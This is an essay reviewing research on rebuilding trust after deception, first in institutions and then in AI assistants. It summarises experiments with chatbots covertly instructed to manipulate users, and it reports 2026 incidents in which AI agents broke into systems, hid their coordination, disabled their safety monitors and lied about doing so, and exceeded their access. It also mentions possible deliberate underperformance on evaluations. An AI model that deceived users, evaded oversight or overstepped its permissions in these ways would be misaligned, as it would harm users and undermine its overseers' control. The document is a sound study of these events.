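In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz argue that after a serious failure, an organisation must put controls in place to prevent the misconduct from happening again, which they call distrust regulation. It must also give people positive evidence of its competence, good intentions and honesty. They describe four stages: an immediate response, a diagnosis of the causes, reforms and an evaluation. The reforms have to reach every part of the organisation that contributed to the failure, because people will notice if, say, a new code of conduct contradicts the way managers earn their bonuses.

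According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, Sim Sitkin and Chris Long find that people often forgive isolated lapses but begin to doubt an institution's values if the problem seems built into its policies or culture.

British food regulation fits this account well. The inquiry into BSE diagnosed the failure, and the reform removed a conflict of interest instead of just promising better behaviour. However, the account puts diagnosis before reform, and the agency opened six months before the inquiry reported. The tobacco companies faced heavy controls, but courts and states imposed them, and the companies showed little sign of honesty, so Gillespie and Dietz would not expect trust to return. Their account explains less about the Stasi, which left behind no organisation that could reform itself.

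These are good matches, but a framework this broad can explain most outcomes afterwards. If trust returns, researchers can conclude that the reforms were thorough, and if it doesn't, that some part of the organisation stayed the same. To test the framework, they would have to rate the reforms before knowing whether trust had returned.

### Trustworthiness instead of trust

Gillespie and Dietz treat the return of trust as the goal. Onora O'Neill disputed that goal in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, where she argued that institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people the means to judge whether they are. Publishing more information does not achieve this if nobody can tell which of it is true. In her view, deception rather than secrecy undermines trust, and people need to be able to trace a claim to whoever made it and check it.

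The Food Standards Agency's figures support her doubts about pursuing trust for its own sake. Trust in the agency fell by nine points between late 2022 and mid-2023 without any comparable scandal in its own work. Trust in government was falling at the same time, and most of the people who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it. The agency's *Food and You 2* survey found that trust had risen again by summer 2025. An agency that judged its success by these figures would have been responding to changes in the national mood.

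The tobacco case supports her argument more strongly. The released documents let people judge the companies by their own words, and a campaign that made young people less trusting probably benefited them.

Trust also matters in its own right, because even a trustworthy food regulator can't protect people who ignore its warnings. Most people will never attend a board meeting or read a scientific committee's advice. They depend on journalists and consumer groups to check for them, so they also have to decide whether to trust those groups. Foreign buyers of Chinese milk had to make the same decision about the government's inspectors.

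O'Neill's advice is also hard to apply to neighbours and strangers. East Germans could use their files to find out who had informed on them, which might have replaced general suspicion with knowledge about particular people. Researchers could test this by comparing trust among people who read their files with trust among similar people who did not.

### Four conditions for recovery

The cases suggest that trust is more likely to return under four conditions:

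- Outsiders can verify what the source does.
- Lying costs the source more than it used to.
- The people responsible have gone.
- Nobody profits from keeping the distrust alive.

The four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, so there are too few cases to test them properly. Trust can also rise when none of the conditions has changed, as Americans' trust in government did after the attacks of September 2001.

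Verification has the best support in theory, since in the Bayesian calculation a proven deceiver could regain trust through checks it could not foresee. The experimental support is weaker, because everyone in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game could see the fair payments, so the experiment did not test whether trust would return without verification. Verification can also confirm that distrust was justified, as it did for the tobacco companies.

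Trust dropped in the last round of the same game, which is some direct evidence that people consider what a source would lose by lying. The evidence about whole populations is poor. The tobacco companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, but neither that settlement nor Facebook's fine is known to have restored trust. Many people may not have known about the payments, or may have thought the companies could easily afford them.

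The evidence on whether removing those responsible restores trust is mixed. *Der Spiegel*'s new chief editor may have helped it keep its readers, but Nixon's resignation did not restore Americans' trust in their government. British voters replaced the government that had mishandled BSE, but when McDonald and Langford questioned their students ten months later, two thirds still didn't trust the government on food safety. Nearly all would trust an agency with a different structure. This suggests that replacing the people matters less than changing the incentives that led them to mislead the public. However, the students were judging an agency that had no track record.

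The explanation with the strongest causal evidence is that distrust lasts when some people benefit from it and promote it. That evidence comes from the Taliban's campaign against vaccination in Pakistan. Campaigners have also helped keep alive the belief that vaccines cause autism. After BSE, by contrast, farmers, supermarkets and ministers all stood to gain from restoring confidence in food.

This evidence shows that people who promote distrust can deepen it, but it doesn't show that trust returns when they stop. The closest test is in Florida, where the state ended a campaign against tobacco companies, which deserved distrust, and smoking later rose among older teenagers. But Dietz and colleagues measured smoking rather than trust, and only in Florida, so they can't show whether the teenagers had begun to trust the companies more or whether smoking would have risen even if the campaign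 had continued.

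## How do people react when an AI assistant misleads them?

Researchers can control an AI assistant in ways they can't control a historical scandal. They can decide how often it gives false advice, whether it has a hidden purpose and when its users find out, and they can randomly assign people to different versions.

Some of these experiments test deception, some test error, and some test warnings shown before or during a conversation. Few let people discover a deception and then measure what they do next. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), for example, participants received cybersecurity advice from an accurate chatbot for three tasks and from a misleading one for the last two. The researchers revealed the switch only after participants had answered the final questions.

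### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested deception and a live warning together. They asked 488 American adults to seek a chatbot's advice on a subject they had no firm opinion about, such as overwork or whether to trust companies with personal data. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. It could use tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority.

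After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without any warning.

Unwarned participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while warned participants moved 3.3 points. The software took the warnings from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which made them more accurate than any real product could offer today. When the researchers asked another AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels matched human readers' labels only slightly more often than expected by chance.

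Warned participants rarely confronted the chatbot. About 41 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives. Most of those who resisted disputed its arguments or asked for different advice.

After participants rated the advice, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate it again.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Unwarned, before and after learning the aim | Warned, before and after learning the aim |
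|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.9 → 3.9 | 3.8 → 3.2 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.7 → 4.1 | 3.7 → 3.3 |
| The advice was biased | 4.3 → 5.3 | 5.6 → 5.9 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.2 → 3.6 | 3.2 → 2.8 |

After learning the aim, unwarned participants changed their opinion of the advice more than warned participants did, but still had a higher opinion of it. They now considered it about as accurate as warned participants had before learning the aim. This resembles the waterworks experiment, in which information about a source made little difference if people received it after accepting the claim.

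Unwarned participants' intention to act on the advice ended only slightly below the middle of the scale. This may not mean they undercorrected, because the question asked about "at least some" of the advice, and a manipulative chatbot can mix harmless suggestions with harmful ones. Smith and colleagues did not ask about the harmful belief again after revealing the aim, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point change in belief remained.

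Participants also rated AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after learning the aim. Agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.0 to 4.5 among unwarned participants and from 4.8 to 4.3 among warned ones. Both groups became less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it.

Participants' trust in AI assistants could have fallen because they generalized from one manipulative chatbot to all the others. But no group talked to an honest chatbot, so part of the fall might have come from answering the same questions twice or from spending half an hour thinking about AI's faults. The experiment does show that the live warnings had their own effect. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points among warned participants and by only 0.06 among unwarned ones.

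Some loss of general trust would be reasonable, because participants had learned that someone could instruct a chatbot to manipulate them through replies that could seem like ordinary advice. Other companies could give their assistants similar instructions.

### Advice that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to false advice, with and without feedback on which answers were correct, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

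| Chatbot's record in the first four rounds | Unsure students, with feedback | Unsure students, no feedback | Confident students, with feedback | Confident students, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The percentages are the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth round. The unsure students, in the first two experiments, discussed a question they had little confidence about, and the chatbot was right about half the time. The 203 confident students, in the third experiment, discussed the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a false answer.

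Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48 and 38 per cent could easily be due to chance. These students could often recognise a false argument, but rejecting one false answer didn't make them warier of the next. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four rounds of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81 per cent of its true answers and 48 per cent of its false ones.

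Feedback made students much less likely to follow the chatbot that had always been wrong, but more likely to be misled by the one that had always been right. When that chatbot finally misled them, two thirds of those who had seen its perfect record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who had received no feedback. An enemy in Sobel's model of credibility would build trust in the same way before lying.

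It was still reasonable for these students to follow the chatbot. The feedback had shown them that it had been right every time before, while two of their own four earlier answers were wrong even though they had been confident about all of them.

After seeing a chatbot give four wrong answers out of four, 61 per cent of unsure students still followed it, which is harder to justify. About 40 per cent might have switched by chance, because they had so little confidence in their own answers. Someone who began with no idea how accurate the chatbot was should have expected its next answer to be right only about one time in six. But a student who had already checked twenty answers from similar chatbots and found nineteen correct could pool the two records, get 19 right out of 24, or 79 per cent, and still reasonably follow the chatbot's advice. Whether these students undercorrected therefore depends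 partly on their earlier experience with chatbots.

The students also couldn't tell deception from error. Those who had received feedback on the always-wrong chatbot rated the possibility that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the possibility that somebody had instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. These experiments therefore show how people react to a poor record. People may react much more strongly to proven deception, since in the *Harbour Gazette* example, proof of intent lowered a reader's confidence in the paper far more than a false claim alone did.

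With practice, people can learn how a system goes wrong. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested error rather than deception. In the study, 200 people saw an AI system's answers and its stated confidence, guessed whether each answer was right, and immediately learned the truth. When the system was overconfident, the share of correct guesses rose from 55 per cent in the first ten of fifty rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten.

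Participants found the task much harder when the system was more likely to be right at low stated confidence than at high. Correct guesses rose from 42 to only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of participants never learned to interpret the confidence figures properly. A consistent liar poses a similar problem, because the liar's claims are useful only to someone who has learned to believe the opposite.

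### From algorithm aversion to high initial trust

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. Other researchers later described algorithm appreciation, in which people rely on a computer's advice too readily. Recent results suggest that people often trust a chatbot from the start and lower their trust if they can see that it is wrong, so neither term describes people well in general.

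The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared a chatbot with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers received advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after every round. Neither kind of adviser chose which answer to defend. Across all rounds, the decision-makers ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent of the time.

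| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Adopted the chatbot's answer in round 5 | Adopted the human's answer in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half of the time | 55% | 45% |

Mistakes reduced people's trust in the chatbot far more than their trust in the human advisers, which resembles algorithm aversion. But people had trusted the chatbot more to begin with. In the first round, before anyone knew its record, they sided with it in 83 per cent of its disagreements. After four correct answers, this rose to 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Even when the chatbot had been wrong half the time, people followed it at least as often as they followed a human with the same record.

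These results don't show that people prefer machines to human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. A physics teacher might have done much better. The advisers were also often defending answers they thought were wrong, and the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as theirs.

Discussing a question with a chatbot also makes people rely on it more. In the third experiment, another 217 students saw only a one-line answer from the chatbot and couldn't discuss the question with it. Of these students, 17 per cent adopted its false answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who discussed the question. The forecasting programs in the older research couldn't defend their mistakes, so people's reactions to them may be a poor guide to how people treat an assistant that can.

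### Which warnings make a difference?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a warning reduces a chatbot's influence. They asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. These told it what to argue for, how to persuade people, and to hide that it was trying to do so.

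Without a label, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With the AI label they moved 13.1 points, a difference no larger than chance would produce. The label added almost no information, since at least 98 per cent of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. The card quoting the chatbot's instructions reduced the change to 6.3 points.

The remaining 6.3 points are not necessarily an undercorrection, because the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence. A true fact is a good reason to change one's mind, even if it comes from a campaigner. People who saw the instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They correctly blamed the organisation behind the chatbot.

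In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), warning people about a chatbot's promotion and labelling the sponsored products had little effect on what they chose. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books and participants weren't told, 61.2 per cent chose one. When participants were warned in advance and the books were marked "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still did, a reduction that could be due to chance.

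| What people learned about the chatbot | Its effect without the warning | Its effect with the warning | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| It promotes sponsored books (Salvi and colleagues) | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one | About 14%, possibly chance |
| It is trying to persuade them, and how (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | Half |
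| Which replies are manipulative, and why (Smith and colleagues) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |

For the books, the last column counts only choices above the 20 per cent that chance would produce. The table suggests that a warning works better when it explains what the chatbot is trying to do and how. But only the two tests by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same chatbot and issues, so the other differences may have other causes.

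One possible cause is that shoppers see sponsored products every day and don't consider them dishonest. An instruction to hide an attempt at persuasion is much stronger evidence of bad intent. Researchers could test this by showing shoppers the chatbot's instructions instead of a "Sponsored" label.

Salvi and colleagues also measured what people did after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. Participants first chose whether to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it. When they chose again after learning about the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had actively persuaded people.

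Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. This was sensible, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others. People can resent how a chatbot influenced them and still be content with what they chose.

### Repairing trust in a machine

Recent experiments on repairing trust in AI systems and robots have mostly dealt with errors. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which stated a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a webpage or an "expert" chatbot later corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere.

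Self-correction damaged trust less than correction by others did, but the experiment can't show whether it restored trust completely, because no group interacted with a version of Drew that made no mistakes. Participants also took the correction as a sign of honesty, although the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. A deceptive assistant could earn trust the same way, by making small mistakes on purpose and then correcting them.

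The evidence on apologies is mixed. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, cites experiments in which apologies helped trust recover. It also describes a theory that an emotional apology with little information has less lasting effect. Users in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they disagreed about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact. That study compared kinds of apology but did not test whether any worked better than no apology.

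An explanation can help restore trust when the machine had a good reason for what it did. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner that at one point refused to help. Their trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to about 4.5. It returned to 7.9 if the robot had explained that it needed to help someone out of the building, but only to 6.2 if it had said only that it was busy. The study tested refusal, not deception, and the robot soon started helping again in both versions.

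Acknowledging a failure helps too. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. They rated the robot higher if it recognised that something had gone wrong. Repeating the same failure did less damage than failing in different ways, perhaps because people knew what to expect. The paper also describes an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

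Showing that a system has improved may restore trust better than any message. Sen and Lee cite research in which a demonstrated improvement raised trust above its original level. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures.

Showing that an assistant no longer has a hidden aim is much harder than showing that it makes fewer mistakes. Users can notice fewer mistakes if they learn the correct answers, but an assistant that has stopped manipulating them may look the same as one that has become better at hiding it. Researchers could test whether outside checks solve this problem by letting people use an assistant for several weeks, revealing its hidden aim, and then giving everyone the same corrected version. They could tell only half of the people that independent auditors had examined it. If that half relied on it more, the audit would have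 restored some trust that the company's own assurances could not.

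## What would the public do if a widely used AI assistant were found to deceive?

Nobody has yet proved that a widely used AI assistant deceived the public for months or years. But lesser incidents in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how people would react, and pollsters asked Americans about AI before and after some of them.

### Rising use and little trust

In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About a quarter used them every day. Yet only 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 per cent expected a negative one.

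The overall share of people with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59 per cent in both years, but it fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats.

Later polls also found widespread distrust. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports the CNN figure below, and the newest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

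| Published in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June (survey in February) | Pew | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |
| June | CNN | Trust AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users | 69% |
| September | Quinnipiac | Not much trust, or none, in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |

The questions differ, so the rising figures don't show that trust fell during the year. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports another Pew survey, from June, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Tangermann concludes that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But concern had already reached 52 per cent by August 2023, so it hardly changed while use was growing fastest.

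In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

Distrust is also less common outside English-speaking countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that the share of people who trust AI exceeds the share who don't by about 50 percentage points on average in Africa, South America and Asia. A scandal could lower trust much further there than in the United States.

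### A flattering chatbot and an altered one

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users used. The new version praised poor ideas and agreed with users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreement. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

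This was a fault rather than deception, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted to mislead users. It did not visibly harm ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that month, so many subscribers objected that it brought GPT-4o back within days.

The changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were deliberate. In February 2025, users discovered a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing the instructions.

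The February change comes closer to deception, because users could not tell from an answer that Grok had left something out. The May change was too conspicuous to fool many people. Both were brief, and xAI said its managers had approved neither, so the two changes don't prove systematic deception by the company.

Morning Consult found that xAI's net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) fell by 5.5 points in a year, the most of any leading AI brand. The altered answers, opinions of Musk, and the later scandal over sexualised images that Grok made of real people may each have contributed.

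### Covert comments on Reddit

In the clearest deception, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI between November 2024 and March 2025 to write more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The comments appeared under false identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the reader's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

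The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Many members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. Reddit as a whole kept growing, from about 108 million daily users in the first quarter of 2025 to 110 million in the second, but sitewide growth is weak evidence of how this one forum's members responded. Better evidence would come from comparing how often they posted before and after April, with members of similar debating forums as controls.

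The members also believed they were arguing with humans. Someone who learns that a stranger on a forum was an AI model has reason to doubt other strangers, but not much reason to doubt an assistant that is openly an AI.

### Misconduct by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and a later report found that they cooperated in concealment.

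OpenAI then began publishing cases of misconduct. By mid-October it had published 19, most of which took place in May or June and came to light months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Many involved unauthorised access but no lying. One agent got past the controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Another spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online.

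A few cases did involve deception. Unreleased models hid errors, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. In October an automated grader tried to file fraudulent reports on an evaluation. The same month, an agent removed a safety monitor from a program and "falsely claimed" to the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These falsehoods were aimed at OpenAI's own staff and systems, not the public.

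A mistake partly explains how Anthropic's models came to break into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The misunderstanding doesn't excuse everything, because when Anthropic edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still attacked. The company also says that Claude, its model, "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", which would make this misconduct without deception.

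Public opinion of AI barely moved. In late September, 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, although the Hugging Face break-in and many of the disclosures came between the two polls. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in October 64 per cent gave The Associated Press and NORC a similar answer (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

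These questions are about AI in general, so people can think worse of OpenAI's agents without changing their answers. People who already expected harm may also have learned little, like the Americans who doubted their government before the Pentagon Papers appeared.

### How an assistant differs from earlier sources

AI assistants share some of the features that kept people reading *Der Spiegel* and using Facebook after their scandals. People use them routinely, and a few companies supply most of the market. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini and 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot, while no other chatbot reached 15 per cent.

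Users also can't check much of what an AI assistant tells them. One in five adults gets medical advice from chatbots. In a survey by the health research organisation KFF, cited by ABC News, 56 per cent of those who regularly use AI for health information felt confident they could tell true from false information. The experiments on consistently wrong chatbots suggest that many of these confident users are mistaken.

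One model answers millions of people, each in private. When Claas Relotius invented details about an American town, its residents could read the article and object. Two people who ask an assistant about the same drug will probably never compare answers, so a hidden bias could mislead both without either noticing. However, investigators can ask a model the same question thousands of times with small changes, which they can't do with a reporter. These tests can reveal deception only if the model behaves the same way during them as it does in ordinary use.

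The company can also change the model overnight, so a good record becomes weaker evidence of honesty over time. Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure that an assistant is honest, and each monthly update has a 2 per cent chance of making an honest assistant deceptive. After a year with no new evidence, the user should be only about 75 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.98¹² ≈ 0.75).

An update can restore an assistant's honesty as quickly as it can introduce deception. Whether users should treat the new version as a new source depends on what went wrong. If an employee added a hidden instruction, deleting it fixes the problem, but doubt remains about who else might add one. If the deception came from the way the company trains its models, the next version may well deceive users too.

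Intent will usually be harder to prove than it was at the *Harbour Gazette*, where investigators found the editor's emails. A company that ordered the deception would leave similar evidence, but if the deception came from training, there may be no order to find. The closest evidence to such an order would be the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In the wallet case, this reasoning included doubts about whether the agent had permission.

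Even with such records, OpenAI has not determined whether the agents that weakened its monitors were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Finding no incriminating text also proves little. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that if its GPT-6 Astra model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

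Without proof of intent to deceive, the assistant's maker could call each false answer an error. As in the *Gazette* example, false claims that could be mistakes should lower trust far less than proven fabrication. The maker could therefore lose much less trust than a newspaper proven to have fabricated the same claims.

### Would people stop using it?

Suppose investigators find internal records proving that one of the three most popular assistants misled people for months about their health, money or votes. The company corrects the assistant and keeps offering it.

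Most users would probably keep using the assistant but say they trusted it less. As a rough forecast for the United States, the share of users who trust its answers would fall by at least 10 percentage points within a month, while the number of weekly users would fall by less than a fifth over six months. No earlier case is similar enough to give exact figures, but Facebook kept its North American users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal even though trust in it fell steeply.

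Much of what people do with assistants also requires little trust, because they can judge a picture or a draft email for themselves. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent thought chatbots hurt it. A scandal about medical answers would not remove that benefit.

Facebook may be a misleading precedent, though, because people can leave an assistant without leaving their friends behind. People do move between assistants. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) found that 33.7 per cent of recent users preferred ChatGPT and 18.2 per cent Gemini, which had gained the most. Employers who feared lawsuits could also switch thousands of workers at once. And a false answer about one's own illness is more personal than a leaked list of Facebook likes.

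The forecast would be wrong if the assistant lost more than a fifth of its weekly users and they stayed away for six months, or if trust in its answers hardly fell. Simply comparing the assistant's usage with its rivals' would overstate the loss, because each person who switches lowers one figure and raises the other. Researchers would also need to know what people still asked the assistant, because a count of weekly users would not show whether people kept it for emails but took their medical questions elsewhere, which would be an almost ideal response.

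### Would they distrust rival assistants?

Trust in rival assistants would probably fall too, though by less. Innocent investment advisers, German carmakers and Chinese dairy firms lost business after others in their industries were found to have deceived people. People who learned that a chatbot had secretly manipulated them also seemed to trust AI assistants in general less.

How much of the public's distrust of rival assistants would be overcorrection depends on what caused the deception. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of the same problem if the deception came from a training method the companies share, and a 5 per cent chance if one company ordered it. Someone who considers the two causes equally likely should put the rival's chance at about 28 per cent. If an inquiry then finds that the company ordered it, that estimate should drop to 5 per cent, and if public distrust of the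 rival didn't fall too, it would become an overcorrection.

If one assistant were found to deceive, its rivals might gain trust. Their makers would have good reason to advertise their honesty, and people who switched would want to believe they had chosen well. Americans already distinguish between brands to some extent. Seven of the ten that Morning Consult tracked lost net trust over a year, while Gemini gained six points. But those changes happened without a major deception by any of the brands, and opinions of a product can rise because it works better.

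To test whether distrust spreads to rival assistants, pollsters would need to have asked the same people how much they trusted each assistant shortly before the exposure. If average trust in the main rivals was no lower a month later, there was no spillover large enough to matter. Asking again after independent auditors had cleared some rivals but not others would show whether people respond to a clearance. Foreign buyers of Chinese milk apparently did not.

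### Would they keep believing what it told them?

Many people would go on believing false things they had learned from the assistant. This forecast has the best experimental support and would be the hardest to check in practice. Ecker and colleagues found that when a source was discredited but its claims were not corrected, the claims kept some of their effect. The scandal would discredit the assistant at once, but correcting millions of separate answers would take far longer.

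People also forget where they learned things, and some would not know that the assistant had misled them. Pew found that 60 per cent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than the 49 per cent who use chatbots. Others would have come across the false claims in a colleague's report or a friend's advice.

An AI company, however, could correct its falsehoods better than any newspaper. If it still had the conversations, it could find everyone who had received a false answer and send them the right one. Facebook sent its users similar notices after Cambridge Analytica. Sen and Lee's chatbot corrected false beliefs about as well as other sources did, but its mistake had been innocent. People might ignore a message from a proven deceiver. The company might also have deleted the conversations to protect privacy, or it might resist giving plaintiffs a list of its victims.

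If the assistant had misled only some of the people who asked a given question, roughly at random, researchers could compare them with the people who got a true answer. The forecast would be wrong if, six months after the deception was exposed, the misled group were no more likely to hold the false belief. If they were still more likely to hold it, researchers could send corrections to a random half of them to measure how much of the remaining false belief a company could remove.

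### Would they leave, or turn to the law?

Governments and courts would probably do more to change the company's conduct than customers leaving would. Most Americans already want the government to act. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89 per cent support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound.

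Few of these people want to give up AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it. People who value a product but distrust its maker have good reason to prefer regulation to a boycott. Regulators can already enforce laws against deceiving consumers, as the Federal Trade Commission did against Facebook.

Wide support in a poll doesn't guarantee a law. The child safety bill that followed the Facebook leak failed despite support from both parties, and President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Two thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans, so demand for regulation may depend on who would carry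 it out.

Complaints could also change a company's behavior faster than the law or lost sales. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, without a court order or any known loss of users. But anyone could see the flattery, and removing it cost the company little. A company would have a reason to keep a hidden deception that made money, and users would have nothing specific to complain about until somebody exposed it.

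The forecast has a two-year deadline because Facebook's settlement with the commission came 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. The forecast would be wrong if neither the United States nor the European Union had imposed a fine, a court order or a new rule because of the deception by then, or if the company's records showed that it had changed its conduct mainly to win back customers.
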